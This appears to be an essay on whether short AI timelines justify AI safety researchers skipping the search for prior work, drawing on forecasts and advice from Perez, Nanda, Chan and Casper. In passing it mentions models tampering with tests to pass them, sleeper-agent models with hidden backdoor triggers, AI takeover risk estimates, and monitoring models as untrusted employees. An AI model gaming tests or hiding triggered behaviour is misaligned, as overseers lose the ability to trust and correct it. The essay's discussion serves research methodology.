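# Whether short AI timelines justify skipping the search for prior work in safety research

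## Searching for prior work, and why a deadline bears on it

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them or because they act against their developers' intentions. Much of the work consists of experiments on language models, which a small team with access to a model can often start within hours. Researchers therefore have to decide at the start of a project whether to look for earlier findings or go straight to the experiment. Some search only briefly or not at all, partly because they believe they have no time to read when transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did or more, is only a few years away. Others also expect transformative AI that soon, but conclude that there is no time to spend months on something already known.

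### What a search can return

Prior work includes the existing papers, forum posts, code and textbooks that answer a research question, supply a method for it or show that an approach fails. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, can detect when the model is lying. A search might turn up a paper reporting this test, which would settle the question at least for the model tested. It might also turn up a labelled set of true and false statements, working code for the probe, or a baseline, which is the simple or established method against which researchers compare a new one. Here the baseline could be asking the model whether it lied. Without a baseline, the researcher can report that the probe is right 80 percent of the time but cannot judge whether that is good. The search might also turn up a known dead end,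 such as a post explaining that someone's probes had detected the topic of a sentence instead of its truth.

The value of these findings also depends on when the researcher learns of them. A baseline found after the experiment still helps, because the team can usually run the comparison late, but a warning that an approach is a dead end is most useful before anyone has tried it.

A "search" can also mean very different amounts of work. A quick check takes between an hour and a day, with or without AI tools: a few queries, a skim of the abstracts, and perhaps a message to someone who knows the topic. A thorough review takes weeks and aims to miss little. One example is *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which maps the mostly peer-reviewed research on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran a hierarchy of keyword queries on Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of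 academic publications, and followed citations outward from 11 influential papers (snowball sampling). After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers from the databases and another 117 from snowballing. They screened titles and abstracts, then read full texts, and ended with 383 papers, which they annotated with keywords. Their search closed on 1 November 2023, more than a year before the review came out, and they warn that a one-off review captures a field only at the moment of querying.

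Nobody needs a review that extensive before training a probe, and a thorough review for a single project would be much narrower. But much of the dispute over searching comes from confusing a thorough review with a quick check. A researcher who says that literature reviews aren't worth the time may be thinking of weeks of reading, while a colleague who insists on checking first may be thinking of an afternoon, so the two could disagree and still do the same amount of searching.

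A search is meant to prevent rediscovery and duplicated effort. Rediscovery is finding something without knowing that others have already found it. Duplicated effort is broader and includes any work spent on a result that someone else already has or is producing at the same time. A researcher who trains the probe without knowing about last year's paper, and gets the same result, has done both. Two teams that begin the same probe experiment in the same week duplicate each other's effort, but neither rediscovers anything, and no search of published work would warn them. A team that deliberately repeats a published experiment to see whether the result holds also duplicates effort.

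### Short timelines at the end of 2026

Short timelines are the belief that transformative AI will probably arrive within a few years. Williams (2026) summarizes the usual argument for this view, which he does not fully share, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The argument is that AI systems will soon automate most of the work of building better AI systems, and that the resulting feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, which will transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams reports that many people working on AI safety have converged on this view.

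The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all now expected this in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the member who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029. The biggest influence on the new forecasts was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up due to AI.

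In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, was five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the matter seriously, which is a reason to read his dates with some care.

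The best-known statement of the season came from Paul Christiano, and it concerns danger more than dates. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a Toronto lecture on 9 November, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He said he had no quantitative model behind the word "high". He thought the odds would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and easily as they could, but he hoped for much better because he did not expect them to go that fast. In September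 he had put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites the news site Gizmodo. Someone with these estimates can still think a takeover in the next three years is unlikely.

Christiano's view of capabilities is more useful to a researcher planning a project. In a podcast interview the same month, he saw "a reasonable chance" that within a year companies would produce AI much better than humans at almost everything (thezvi, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). In his second Toronto lecture, he found no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

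Many informed people expect something slower. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the interviewer Yascha Mounk in July 2026 (*Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*) that AI may be as large a change as electricity or the industrial revolutions. He does expect transformative AI by that measure, but thinks it will take "decades, not months or years" because there are so many bottlenecks between building a capable model and using it across an economy. In a keynote lecture the same month, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues expect recursive self-improvement to begin in 2027. Williams also leans towards the sceptics, though he grants that none of their arguments is decisive.

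After a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that cars still cannot drive themselves under all conditions and that robots cannot do what an eight-year-old can do without training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He was talking about what AI can do today, and he gave no date for when it might do more.

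People who predicted earlier dates have recently been more accurate, at least about capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had predicted much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Company leaders had predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. These results make it harder to dismiss a forecast merely because it sounds extreme, but they bear little on Narayanan's argument, which is about how long the world takes to absorb a technology.

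The forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of software engineering at an AI company had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. A researcher who plans around such a date should expect it to change again before the project ends.

Short timelines affect reading habits partly because they increase the share of the remaining time that reading takes. A month of reading takes up a twelfth of a one-year horizon and less than a hundredth of a ten-year one. A day's check takes well under one percent of either. A month spent rebuilding a result that somebody already has takes up the same share as a month of reading, so two people with identical timelines can disagree about whether to search first.

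### How a laboratory turns a date into a policy

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain how Google DeepMind's timelines shape its choice of safety work. Some approaches could offer more robust, general theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. Ad hoc, empirical approaches would be ready sooner but have rough edges. The laboratory uses a few background assumptions to choose between them, and the paper spells out what follows from each.

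Shah and colleagues say they are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They conclude that their approach should be "anytime", meaning that the company could put the mitigations in place quickly if necessary. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit easily into the way companies already train and run models, such as training a model to decline harmful requests and monitoring its use for signs of misuse.

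Shah and colleagues make two further assumptions about the speed of progress. The first is that AI could come to automate research and so accelerate its own development, which would leave very little calendar time to notice a new problem and react. AI systems may then have to do more of the safety work themselves. The second is that capabilities will not leap in one step from today's chatbots to something that makes all human work obsolete. That assumption lets them test the approach as models improve and put off problems specific to much more powerful systems.

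The policy depends only on the possibility that AGI will arrive by 2030. Since the document appeared, predicted dates have moved closer. Hassabis now says 2028 or 2029, and Alex Turner, a core contributor to the document who has since left the company, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV.

This is a rule for choosing which mitigations to develop. Researchers who skip the search on grounds of urgency are themselves extending it to how much to read before an experiment. The plan by Shah and colleagues itself draws on older work in places. To handle the possibility that training fails and a model has goals its developers did not intend, they borrow heavily from computer security and propose treating the model much as a company would treat an employee it cannot trust, with restricted access and constant monitoring.

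### Where safety research appears

The time a search takes, and how much it misses, depend on where the work is. Safety researchers publish at conferences and in journals, and they post preprints, which are papers put online before peer review or without it. AI companies put research on their own websites. Much more appears on two web forums, LessWrong and the smaller, curated Alignment Forum, where an author can post a finding without waiting for reviewers.

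Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, tried to gather all of this for alignment, the part of safety research concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Their collection held 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 1,326 from blogs and personal websites, and 707 preprints from arXiv, the field's main preprint server. The rest included wiki entries, transcripts of talks and interviews, newsletter summaries, reports and 23 books. Preprints made up only about an eighth of the items, though the count treats a wiki entry the same as a long paper. The numbers are also four years old, and the field was already growing fast. Yearly output on the forum and arXiv had risen from under 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400.

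Even researchers who set out to catalogue the field missed a lot of it at first. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that their count of preprints dropped sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing, and suspected that they had missed some preprints. They trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on the AI section of the preprint server. It picked out 4,621 articles, and with these included, preprints were growing as fast as forum posts. Some of the added articles must be false positives, since in testing the classifier ranked a true alignment paper above a merely related one about three times in four.

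Kirchner and colleagues say the work is scattered because researchers chose quick, informal channels to exchange ideas faster. This produced a "diffuse research landscape" that newcomers struggle to navigate. Theoretical work tended to go to the forum and applied work to the preprint server, so a researcher who knows only one of them will have a lopsided idea of what exists.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed the academic literature and arrived at nearly the opposite picture of the field. Their databases leave out most preprints, which they acknowledge are often the first outlet for safety research, and they did not cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Their review began with more than 2,700 papers, but it therefore omits the largest single source in Kirchner and colleagues' original collection. No search can find some work, because it is in drafts that circulate among colleagues or inside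 the companies. According to Infobae, Christiano complained in Toronto that the companies hold the key information.

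## The case for starting without a search

The field's work is scattered, and companies keep some of it to themselves, so a researcher may doubt that a search would find the right document at all. The full case for skipping the search goes further:

1. Little time remains before transformative AI, so each day of a safety researcher's work is precious.
2. A thorough review takes many days.
3. Prior work seldom answers the question a safety researcher is asking.
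4. Repeating a known result is cheap, and partly useful.
5. The researcher should therefore start the experiment at once.

The argument combines statements that the people below made for different purposes. None of them makes the whole argument, and several recommend at least some reading.

### How precious a day is

The clearest statements of urgency are about writing papers, so applying them to reading is an inference. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects AGI within two years might think "We need to be kicking into action" and see writing papers as standing around. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, says in the same article that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and compares three months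 at the frontier to three years elsewhere. Anyone who finds that wait too long would probably also object to spending a month on reading.

One reader applied the point to study in a comment on a 2022 forum post for new alignment researchers. If AGI was two or three years away, the reader wrote, two years of preparation would use up much of the time left. The reader added that even with five to ten years, it might be better to work on the problem directly. Four years have now passed, and a newcomer who had chosen the two years of study would have finished in 2024. The estimate may have been reasonable at the time, but a plan that gives up all preparation because of a predicted date depends on that prediction being right.

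A near deadline also does not guarantee that a day's work achieves more. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, distinguishes the probability of a timeline from the "leverage" of a strategy, meaning its expected impact if that timeline is right. With eighteen months left, for example, a new method for detecting lies might come too late for any company to adopt it. The urgency premise is most plausible for researchers whose results can still reach someone who will act on them.

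### How long a thorough review takes

*7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (Akash and Thomas Larsen, 2022), the forum post that drew the comment about preparation, is the best-known warning against reading too much. The first trap it lists is the belief that one must be up to date on the literature before contributing ideas. Akash and Larsen consider staying up to date useful, but say that nobody has to read everything first, and they encourage newcomers to write down naive hypotheses. The reason they give is that other people's ideas are hard to set aside once read, and they do not mention a deadline at this point.

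Akash and Larsen do discuss time under another trap, spending years on the mathematics and computer science behind alignment. They claim a newcomer can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year. Guy Raveh, a commenter, objected that many researchers who had made important contributions have PhDs, and that nobody was close to solving alignment, so being able to follow current research might not be worth much without a broader education. This is a serious objection to their advice on training, but it has less force against the advice to try out a hypothesis before reading everything, which someone with a PhD could also follow. Akash and Larsen also caution that readers can overcorrect for every trap on the list.

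Reading also tends to take longer than planned. Ethan Perez, who leads safety research projects at Anthropic, said in an interview about choosing projects that he had seen many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment. Much of what they read criticises other people's proposals. Perez describes a newcomer who finds a strong critique of an idea, concludes that the idea may not be worth pursuing, and decides to take another month or three to work out what to do.

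A literature review that takes an experienced researcher two weeks could take a newcomer much longer and teach them less. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* (2026) is by a researcher who began urging forum authors in 2022 to include a related-work section, which says what earlier work exists and how the new work differs. The researcher has since concluded that knowing the literature is much harder than it seemed, because there are a great many papers and junior people often lack the skills to read one quickly or to check that they have understood it. The researcher still thinks a general picture of the work around one's topic is valuable.

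### Questions that older papers could not study

*Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections*, whose author wants people to read more, calls it silly to assume that academics have nothing to offer, but grants that their papers rarely contain exactly the answer a safety researcher is looking for. People who dismissed safety work as "already done in 1985" were generally wrong, though the literature often does contain useful ideas.

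Perez had a similar impression of work in progress. When another group seems to be doing the same project, he recommends talking with them for half an hour, and says the two groups are almost always solving somewhat different problems. He expected real overlap to become more common if the field grew a lot. The field has been growing. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, so his impression may be less true now.

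New AI models are the best reason to expect a gap in the literature. Perez says that each clearly more capable generation of models leaves many easy questions that nobody has explored, and he tells his collaborators to play with every new capability. His examples were GPT-4, models that can process images, and the code interpreter, a tool that lets a chatbot run the programs it writes. A paper can report only on models that existed at the time of its experiments. Before chatbots could run code, nobody could observe whether one would tamper with a test to pass it, so even a perfect search would have found no such observation.

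Old answers can also go out of date. In *You should delay engineering-heavy research* (2025), a safety researcher reviews papers they worked on in 2024. One describes a competition in which some teams defended a language model against malicious prompts and others attacked it. The outcome depended heavily on how capable the models were, and those models were already outdated, so the researcher doubts that the findings will stay useful. A reader today would learn little about whether the same defences protect a current model, but could still learn how to set up such a competition, which took most of the effort.

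A new model therefore weakens an old paper's answer more than its method. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe can detect lies. A paper from last year cannot settle whether the probe works on a model released this month, but the paper's true/false labels still hold, and its baseline is still the obvious comparison. The premise is sound if "answer" means a finding about a particular model, but much weaker if the researcher would also want a dataset or a warning.

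New models also lead many teams to the same idea at the same time, and no search can prevent that. The researcher who reviewed their own 2024 papers mentions one on extracting part of a commercial language model. Another group independently did much of the same work and published a week later.

### When trying is quicker than reading

An experiment on a language model can take less time than finding out whether somebody has already done it. In *My research process* (2025), Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of such models, explains the working style this encourages. He calls the path from an idea for an experiment to its result a feedback loop. Researchers usually begin a project confused and need several loops before they understand the problem. Each loop depends on the result of the previous one, so extra people cannot run them all at once, and the project speeds up mainly when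 each loop is shorter. Nanda advises choosing the next step by how much information it yields for the time it takes, which usually means running a quick, rough experiment before a long, conclusive one.

Perez considers a feedback loop of more than a day a warning sign, because the researcher can no longer start an experiment in the evening and see the result the next morning. A project that needs a month of work before its first result is worse. In his written tips for empirical alignment research, he says that a single message to a model can sometimes settle a doubt, and that always looking for the quickest test can yield ten or more times as much information in the same time. His example of an excellent collaborator is someone who discusses an idea with him one day and tells him the next day whether it worked.

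Suppose a researcher wonders whether a new model behaves better when told in the prompt that it is being tested. Writing twenty requests, sending each with and without that statement, and comparing the replies takes about an hour. Finding three papers on the topic, working out which models they used, and judging whether the results carry over could easily take an afternoon. Reading the papers first wouldn't save the hour of testing, because none of them covers the new model.

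In one of his own projects, Perez wanted test questions that would reveal whether models say they seek power. He was paying a company to have its workers write them, with about a week between rounds. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the questions instead. By the end of the weekend he had a set that worked, and the method could produce hundreds. By trying the idea, he learned in two days what he could otherwise have debated for weeks.

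Another of Perez's stories complicates the case. As an intern at DeepMind, he was looking through large datasets for questions that people could not easily answer. A colleague asked whether he had tried generating them with a language model, and sent him examples right after their meeting. Perez changed the whole project that week. He had been experimenting and filtering data for some time, but the shortcut came from a conversation, which is one of the quickest ways to find out what other people know.

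Fast iteration also suits some research less well. Perez suggests that developing training from human feedback may have taken many person-months before it produced results, and nobody should repeat work of that size by accident. He considers heavy experimentation less suitable for conceptual research and for areas where others have already picked the easy questions. A reader of his tips asked whether they still apply now that anyone with an AI agent can run a batch of experiments quickly. The reader suggested that the hard part is now keeping a sense of direction and recognising which results matter. If so, repeating an experiment takes less time than it used to, but it still takes a large share of the researcher's attention, even when the repetition is pointless.

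### What a repeated result is worth

Lawrence Chan's *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, a forum post from December 2022, contains the fullest argument for early experiments. Chan uses "touching reality" to mean getting concrete feedback on an idea, usually from an experiment and sometimes from a proof. Writing code does not count until it produces a result that could show the idea is wrong. He gives four reasons: a newcomer's own ideas may be bad, other people's published ideas may be bad or misleading, tools may not work as expected, and a concrete example makes an idea easier to explain.

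Two of these reasons support repeating work. Chan says that the abstracts of many machine learning papers claim more than the results support. Even an honest paper may leave out an assumption or a code detail that the algorithm needs to work. He therefore thinks it is almost always worth reproducing each algorithm separately before building on it.

Chan had learned this at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where he spent several months on a project that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to represent their own uncertainty. Impressive papers by well-known professors had made him and his colleagues optimistic, but the networks were hard to get working and nothing came of the project. A few months later, an engineer at the centre found that many of these algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions. Chan thinks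 he could have saved much of the effort by trying such problems first.

The story supports testing papers before believing them more than it supports ignoring them. Chan could reproduce a published algorithm only because he knew about it. He mainly criticizes a different mistake, in which a newcomer reads a few papers, forms an ambitious hypothesis and then spends months on a detailed plan without testing any part of it. Someone who repeats a result by accident, unlike someone who does it on purpose, also doesn't know which number to compare theirs with. They may get a different answer and never notice the conflict, so they lose much of the benefit that Chan describes. The premise that repetition is "partly useful" still holds, but the usefulness is limited when the repetition is accidental.

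Chan reviewed his own post in December 2024 and thought the core idea had held up. He would have added one more reason, that small concrete results keep researchers motivated. He had written the post for people who planned too long, but he no longer actively recommended it, because safety research had become far more experimental and others had since given the same advice.

### Which premises need the deadline

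Of the premises for starting without a search, only the claim that little time remains depends on when transformative AI will arrive. A thorough review takes weeks and some experiments take an hour, whether the date is 2028 or 2060. As long as developers keep releasing new models, old papers cannot describe them, even if AI takes decades to transform the economy, as Narayanan expects.

People also give this advice for reasons unrelated to AI timelines. In *Should you familiarize yourself with the literature*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruism, the opening post leans towards letting people publish ideas before they know the literature. The arguments are about originality and learning by reasoning things out for oneself, and nobody in the discussion mentions AI timelines. Chan recalls that when he wrote his post, people in his field expected AI to take longer than they did two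 years later. Most of the case for starting early would still apply to a researcher who believed transformative AI was forty years away.

Short timelines have more bearing on whether to start at once. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* recommends waiting with some projects, because AI tools keep reducing the time it takes to write code. It proposes that researchers assume coding time halves every year and, before any large project, explain why it has to happen now and not in two years, when eight weeks of programming would take two. The post makes exceptions for work that loses value with delay, such as finding a security flaw before attackers do, and for work that unblocks other researchers. Short timelines are a good reply to this proposal, since a researcher who expects transformative AI in two years cannot put much off until then. They are a much weaker reason to skip a search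 that would delay the project by a few hours.

### From "no thorough review" to "no search"

The weakest version of the argument concludes that because a thorough review takes a long time, researchers should not search at all. But the many days a review takes are not a reason to skip a quick check. Akash and Larsen's warning against having to read everything still allows for some reading. Perez also doesn't advise against searching, and now favours a little quick reading before entering a new area.

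The other premises do not fill this gap in the argument. A quick check can turn up a method, a baseline or a known dead end, even if prior work seldom contains the exact answer. Repeating earlier work wastes little time when the experiment takes an hour, but far more when it takes two months of building to get the first result. One commenter in the forum discussion made a similar distinction about writing. The commenter thought someone posting a quick, low-confidence idea need not dig into the literature, but someone about to spend many hours on a confident post should know it. Another wanted authors on technical subjects to do at least a quick Google Scholar search before posting.

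The argument for starting without a search is strongest for a small first experiment on a new model. A search may well take longer than the work it could save, and the researcher would have to run the experiment anyway. The argument weakens as the planned work grows, and nothing in its premises justifies skipping an afternoon's search before a month of work.

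## The case for searching first, and the middle position

Short timelines can be a reason to search for prior work first, because repeating known work wastes a larger share of the time left. A researcher with two years left who needs three months per project will finish eight projects. If one of them repeats a published paper, that researcher loses an eighth of their remaining contribution. A researcher with forty years left would lose the same three months, but that is one project in 160.

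The loss also falls on other people. While a team rebuilds a known result, it isn't studying the problem it would otherwise have chosen, and anyone who needed that answer has to wait. Missing a warning about a dead end can set a team back as much as missing a result. An afternoon of searching can prevent either loss and takes little time by comparison.

The value of searching first depends on how likely a project is to repeat earlier work. People who start without a search think repetition is unlikely, because older papers rarely address their question. Stephen Casper thought it was common enough to argue publicly for more reading in 2023, and his reasons do not depend on when advanced AI arrives.

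### Casper's reasons for reading

Casper was then a PhD student at MIT working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In a series of forum posts, he wrote that he had often heard people in AI safety's interpretability community tell junior researchers not to focus much on reading and to start projects right away. He agreed that nothing replaces the experience of working on a project, but he thought that researchers who ignore the wider literature become insular and develop blind spots. He said he was quick to object to such advice.

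The safety community Casper described was small. Most of its work came from a few places whose members knew one another and read the same forum, and much of it pursued a handful of approaches. A 2022 survey of interpretability methods that Casper co-wrote had 21 subsections. Only one covered "circuits", the approach most popular among safety researchers, and the safety community's work made up a significant part of only four. The count depends on how the survey divides the subject, but someone who had read only the safety community's papers would have missed most of the methods it covers.

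Casper worried most that safety researchers would reinvent, rename and repeat work that others had already finished. Most of his examples are ideas that safety researchers had studied under new names. A reader who agreed with him argued that if hundreds of people are trying to answer the same underlying question, someone who doesn't know their work is unlikely to have a new insight about it.

Casper also expected outside work to supply ideas, and he wanted the community's research bets to be less correlated. People who learn the field from the same few papers tend to share assumptions, and one wrong assumption can make many projects fail at once. Researchers who draw on different literatures are less likely to all fail together, so some of them may succeed. This matters more if timelines are short, since the field may not have time to try again. Casper also wanted safety researchers to stay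 relevant to the rest of machine learning and on good terms with it, which is hard when the two groups use different words for the same thing.

An afternoon's search before a project mainly helps a researcher avoid repeating earlier work. It is too short to diversify the approaches a field pursues or to get to know another research community. Casper's argument as a whole therefore supports a habit of reading outside one's own circle, which takes far more time than a quick check. A researcher with little time could accept his point about repetition and decide that the rest would take too long.

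In a discussion of the posts with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Casper conceded that there is too much machine learning literature for anyone to read it all, and described himself as a victim of the same narrowing. He also allowed that parallel work under different names can enrich a subject. Turing machines and the lambda calculus are equivalent ways of defining computation, and computer scientists arguably understand more for having studied both. He asked only that safety researchers put somewhat more effort into not rehashing and renaming things.

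Casper's evidence that useful work exists outside the safety community is suggestive. He had listed 21 or 22 papers that in his view showed interpretability tools, or similar ones, doing something an engineer would want, such as finding faults in a model. Most were by people who were not typical members of the community. He called the list subjective, arbitrary and incomplete. When Filan asked which outside work deserved to be better known, Casper named some research on generating inputs that expose a model's flaws and a laboratory at MIT, and said his answer wasn't very good. The list shows that a reader would find something of value, but not how often a particular project would have gone differently.

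Casper told Filan that if highly capable systems may arrive soon, many people should be working on practical applications of interpretability. He did not use short timelines to argue for or against reading prior work.

### A day in the library or a month in the laboratory

Chemists make a point similar to Casper's when they joke that months in the laboratory can save hours in the library. The joke probably goes back to Frank Westheimer, a Harvard chemist who died in 2007. The best evidence is a tribute from four of his colleagues, *Frank Henry Westheimer* (Harvard Gazette, 2008). They recall him asking a research student why anyone would spend a day in the library when a month of laboratory work would teach the same thing. They don't name the student or give a date.

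The origin of the popular wording is less certain. *Frank Westheimer Quotes*, a page on the quotation site AZ Quotes, traces it to an article of "laws for librarians" by Jean Crampon in *Library Journal* in October 1988. By the 1990s it was circulating among computer users. David Wittman quoted it as "Westheimer's discovery" in a newsgroup exchange (Smith and Wittman, 1996) and said he got it from a Unix program that displays short sayings. *Why Nanoscience Needs Standardized Protocols*, a 2025 article, instead credits Paul Mulvaney with a version in which six months in the laboratory save one hour in the library. The account from Westheimer's colleagues is the strongest because they knew him, but it supports the idea of the joke more than the wording people now repeat.

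The joke that months in the laboratory can save hours in the library is funny because the listener already knows the answer was in the library, which a researcher starting a project doesn't know. *A couple of months in the laboratory*, a short note from the American research organisation MITRE, points out that the reverse is equally true: months in the library can easily save a few hours in the laboratory. Because it is difficult to tell which situation one is in, the note suggests spending a few hours in each place before committing months to either.

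The nanoscience article turns the joke into a similar rule. It recommends a literature search before every experiment, without exception, but allows only two to three hours for it, using tools such as Google Scholar and the AI search engine Perplexity. The joke's trade-off between search time and experiment time comes from chemistry, where an experiment can take weeks, so it does not apply to a language model test that takes an hour.

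### Perez's day of critical reading

Ethan Perez has tried both extremes. Early on, he would spend a month reading prior work and thinking before he chose a project. He later lost faith in the reading because much of it had little to do with alignment, and his questions differed enough from the older ones that he could not use many of the answers. By the time he was interviewed about choosing projects, soon after his team's paper on "sleeper agents" (models trained to behave badly only when a hidden trigger appears), he had come to a view between the two.

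Perez now thinks the right amount of reading depends on the topic. Before starting in a new area, he would do some quick reading to see how much relevant work exists, and he would be critical about what counts as relevant. If he found nothing that looked useful after a day, he would stop and run his own experiments. If he did find something interesting, he would "definitely chase that", because it gives the project knowledge it doesn't have to produce itself.

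This rule limits the time lost when there is nothing to find and lets the researcher keep reading when there is something. A researcher who instead sets aside a fixed month for reading commits the time before knowing whether the topic deserves it. Henry Sleight, who was working with Perez and moderated the conversation, said he had been nervous that he was about to hear alignment researchers' classic advice to skip the papers and just do the empirical work.

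Perez's main example of a topic worth reading up on is adversarial robustness, or how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it fail. He found a lot of directly relevant work there, although nobody had tackled some of the questions that matter for alignment. He would tell collaborators working on robustness to manipulated images that they probably need to spend more time on the older papers. He thinks this is also true to some extent of sleeper agents. Casper's conversation with Filan helps explain why. Hidden triggers of this kind, called backdoors or Trojans, were studied in computer security before machine learning, so researchers outside AI safety had their own reasons to study them.

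Perez saw newer topics differently. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, few alignment researchers worked on language models and almost everything about them was unexplored. He could test in a day or two whether such a model learns from written feedback, and the promising result led to a paper.

However, a topic does not stay new. Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, who was interviewing Perez, suggested that Perez's change of mind had as much to do with the growth of empirical alignment research as with Perez's own experience. Anyone starting a project by then faced dozens of LessWrong posts, a stack of papers and many people to talk to. Perez agreed. If Balesni was right, the day of reading should turn up something more often today than it did when they spoke, and reading almost nothing, as Perez once did, may have suited the field only when it was smaller.

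Perez makes exceptions for very small experiments. He once wondered whether models know when someone is training or testing them, so he asked a model a few questions to see if the answers were interesting. He says he may not have spent even half a day reading about the topic beforehand. He knew that people cared about it, and he could find out whether he could make progress by sending a few messages. The day of reading is for entering an area, and a researcher can put it off until a small trial has shown that the area is worth entering.

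The rule tells the researcher to stop if nothing seems relevant, but someone who has known the topic for only a day is poorly placed to judge that. If the useful papers use another term for the same idea, as in Casper's examples, the search will miss them and the researcher will move on, wrongly believing they have checked. Experience helps, and Perez had plenty of it, but a newcomer's day with the topic may be worth much less than his. The forum author who once urged everyone to write related-work sections now doubts that junior researchers can read a literature quickly.

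### Half an hour with the other team

Perez also recommends a half-hour talk with a team that seems to be doing the same project. He judges that team's plans as critically as he does papers. The problems usually differ, so both teams can normally carry on. If the problem is identical and the other team has already made relevant progress, he would join them or switch areas.

Balesni pressed Perez on a harder case, in which both teams are just starting and cannot work together because they belong to different organisations or live in different time zones. Perez thought one group should probably take the project and the other should leave it, and said he had done this himself. He expected the conversation to be awkward, but he was usually pleased to learn that someone else would pursue a good idea, because it freed him to do something else.

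Half an hour of asking around is a short time to spend on information that no database contains. It requires knowing whom to ask, which is easier for a researcher at Anthropic than for someone working alone. It also cannot reveal a project that nobody has begun. One reader of the interview criticised Perez's whole way of choosing projects for this reason, arguing that someone who picks whatever looks quick and whatever people are already discussing will tend to do work that somebody else would soon have done anyway. Perez guessed that they disagreed about whether alignment research lacks good ideas or people to carry them out. If it lacks ideas, the criticism is serious, and checking for prior work does not answer it.

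### Nanda's advice to newcomers

Neel Nanda thinks the amount of searching should depend on the project's purpose. His September 2025 guide to becoming a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model, has three stages. In the first, newcomers learn the basics for at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. He warns them against spending months reading every paper they can find before writing any code, a mistake he considers common among academic types. He advises mixing some papers with coding exercises and small investigations, because newcomers learn from a project which gaps in their knowledge matter.

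For the next two to four weeks, newcomers do throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. Nanda tells them not to worry about novelty, since the purpose is to learn how to run and interpret experiments. Nobody intends to publish these projects, so there is little reason to search for prior work to check that they are original. A newcomer who unknowingly repeats a known result still gets the practice.

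His advice changes once people move on to full research projects, where he tells them to "Check first!" He writes that accidentally repeating others' work is a common mistake in his field, and that researchers have much less of an excuse for it now that language models can carry out literature reviews. In a footnote, he exempts people who reproduce earlier work on purpose or want to show that it was shoddy.

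Knowing the literature also matters at the end of a project. Readers will ask about the standard baselines and familiar pitfalls, and Nanda says that nobody will believe a paper whose author doesn't know them. But he warns researchers not to trust everything they read, because many papers are misleading or false. He is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

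Nanda describes another hazard that a search can make worse. Interpretability has fads, lines of work that are popular for a year or so until people find their limits and move on. Newcomers catching up on the literature often start projects in areas that he thinks are no longer productive. His most recent example is a wave of small improvements to sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. A search would have turned up plenty of those papers, but a newcomer would have done better to ask someone in the field whether interest was fading.

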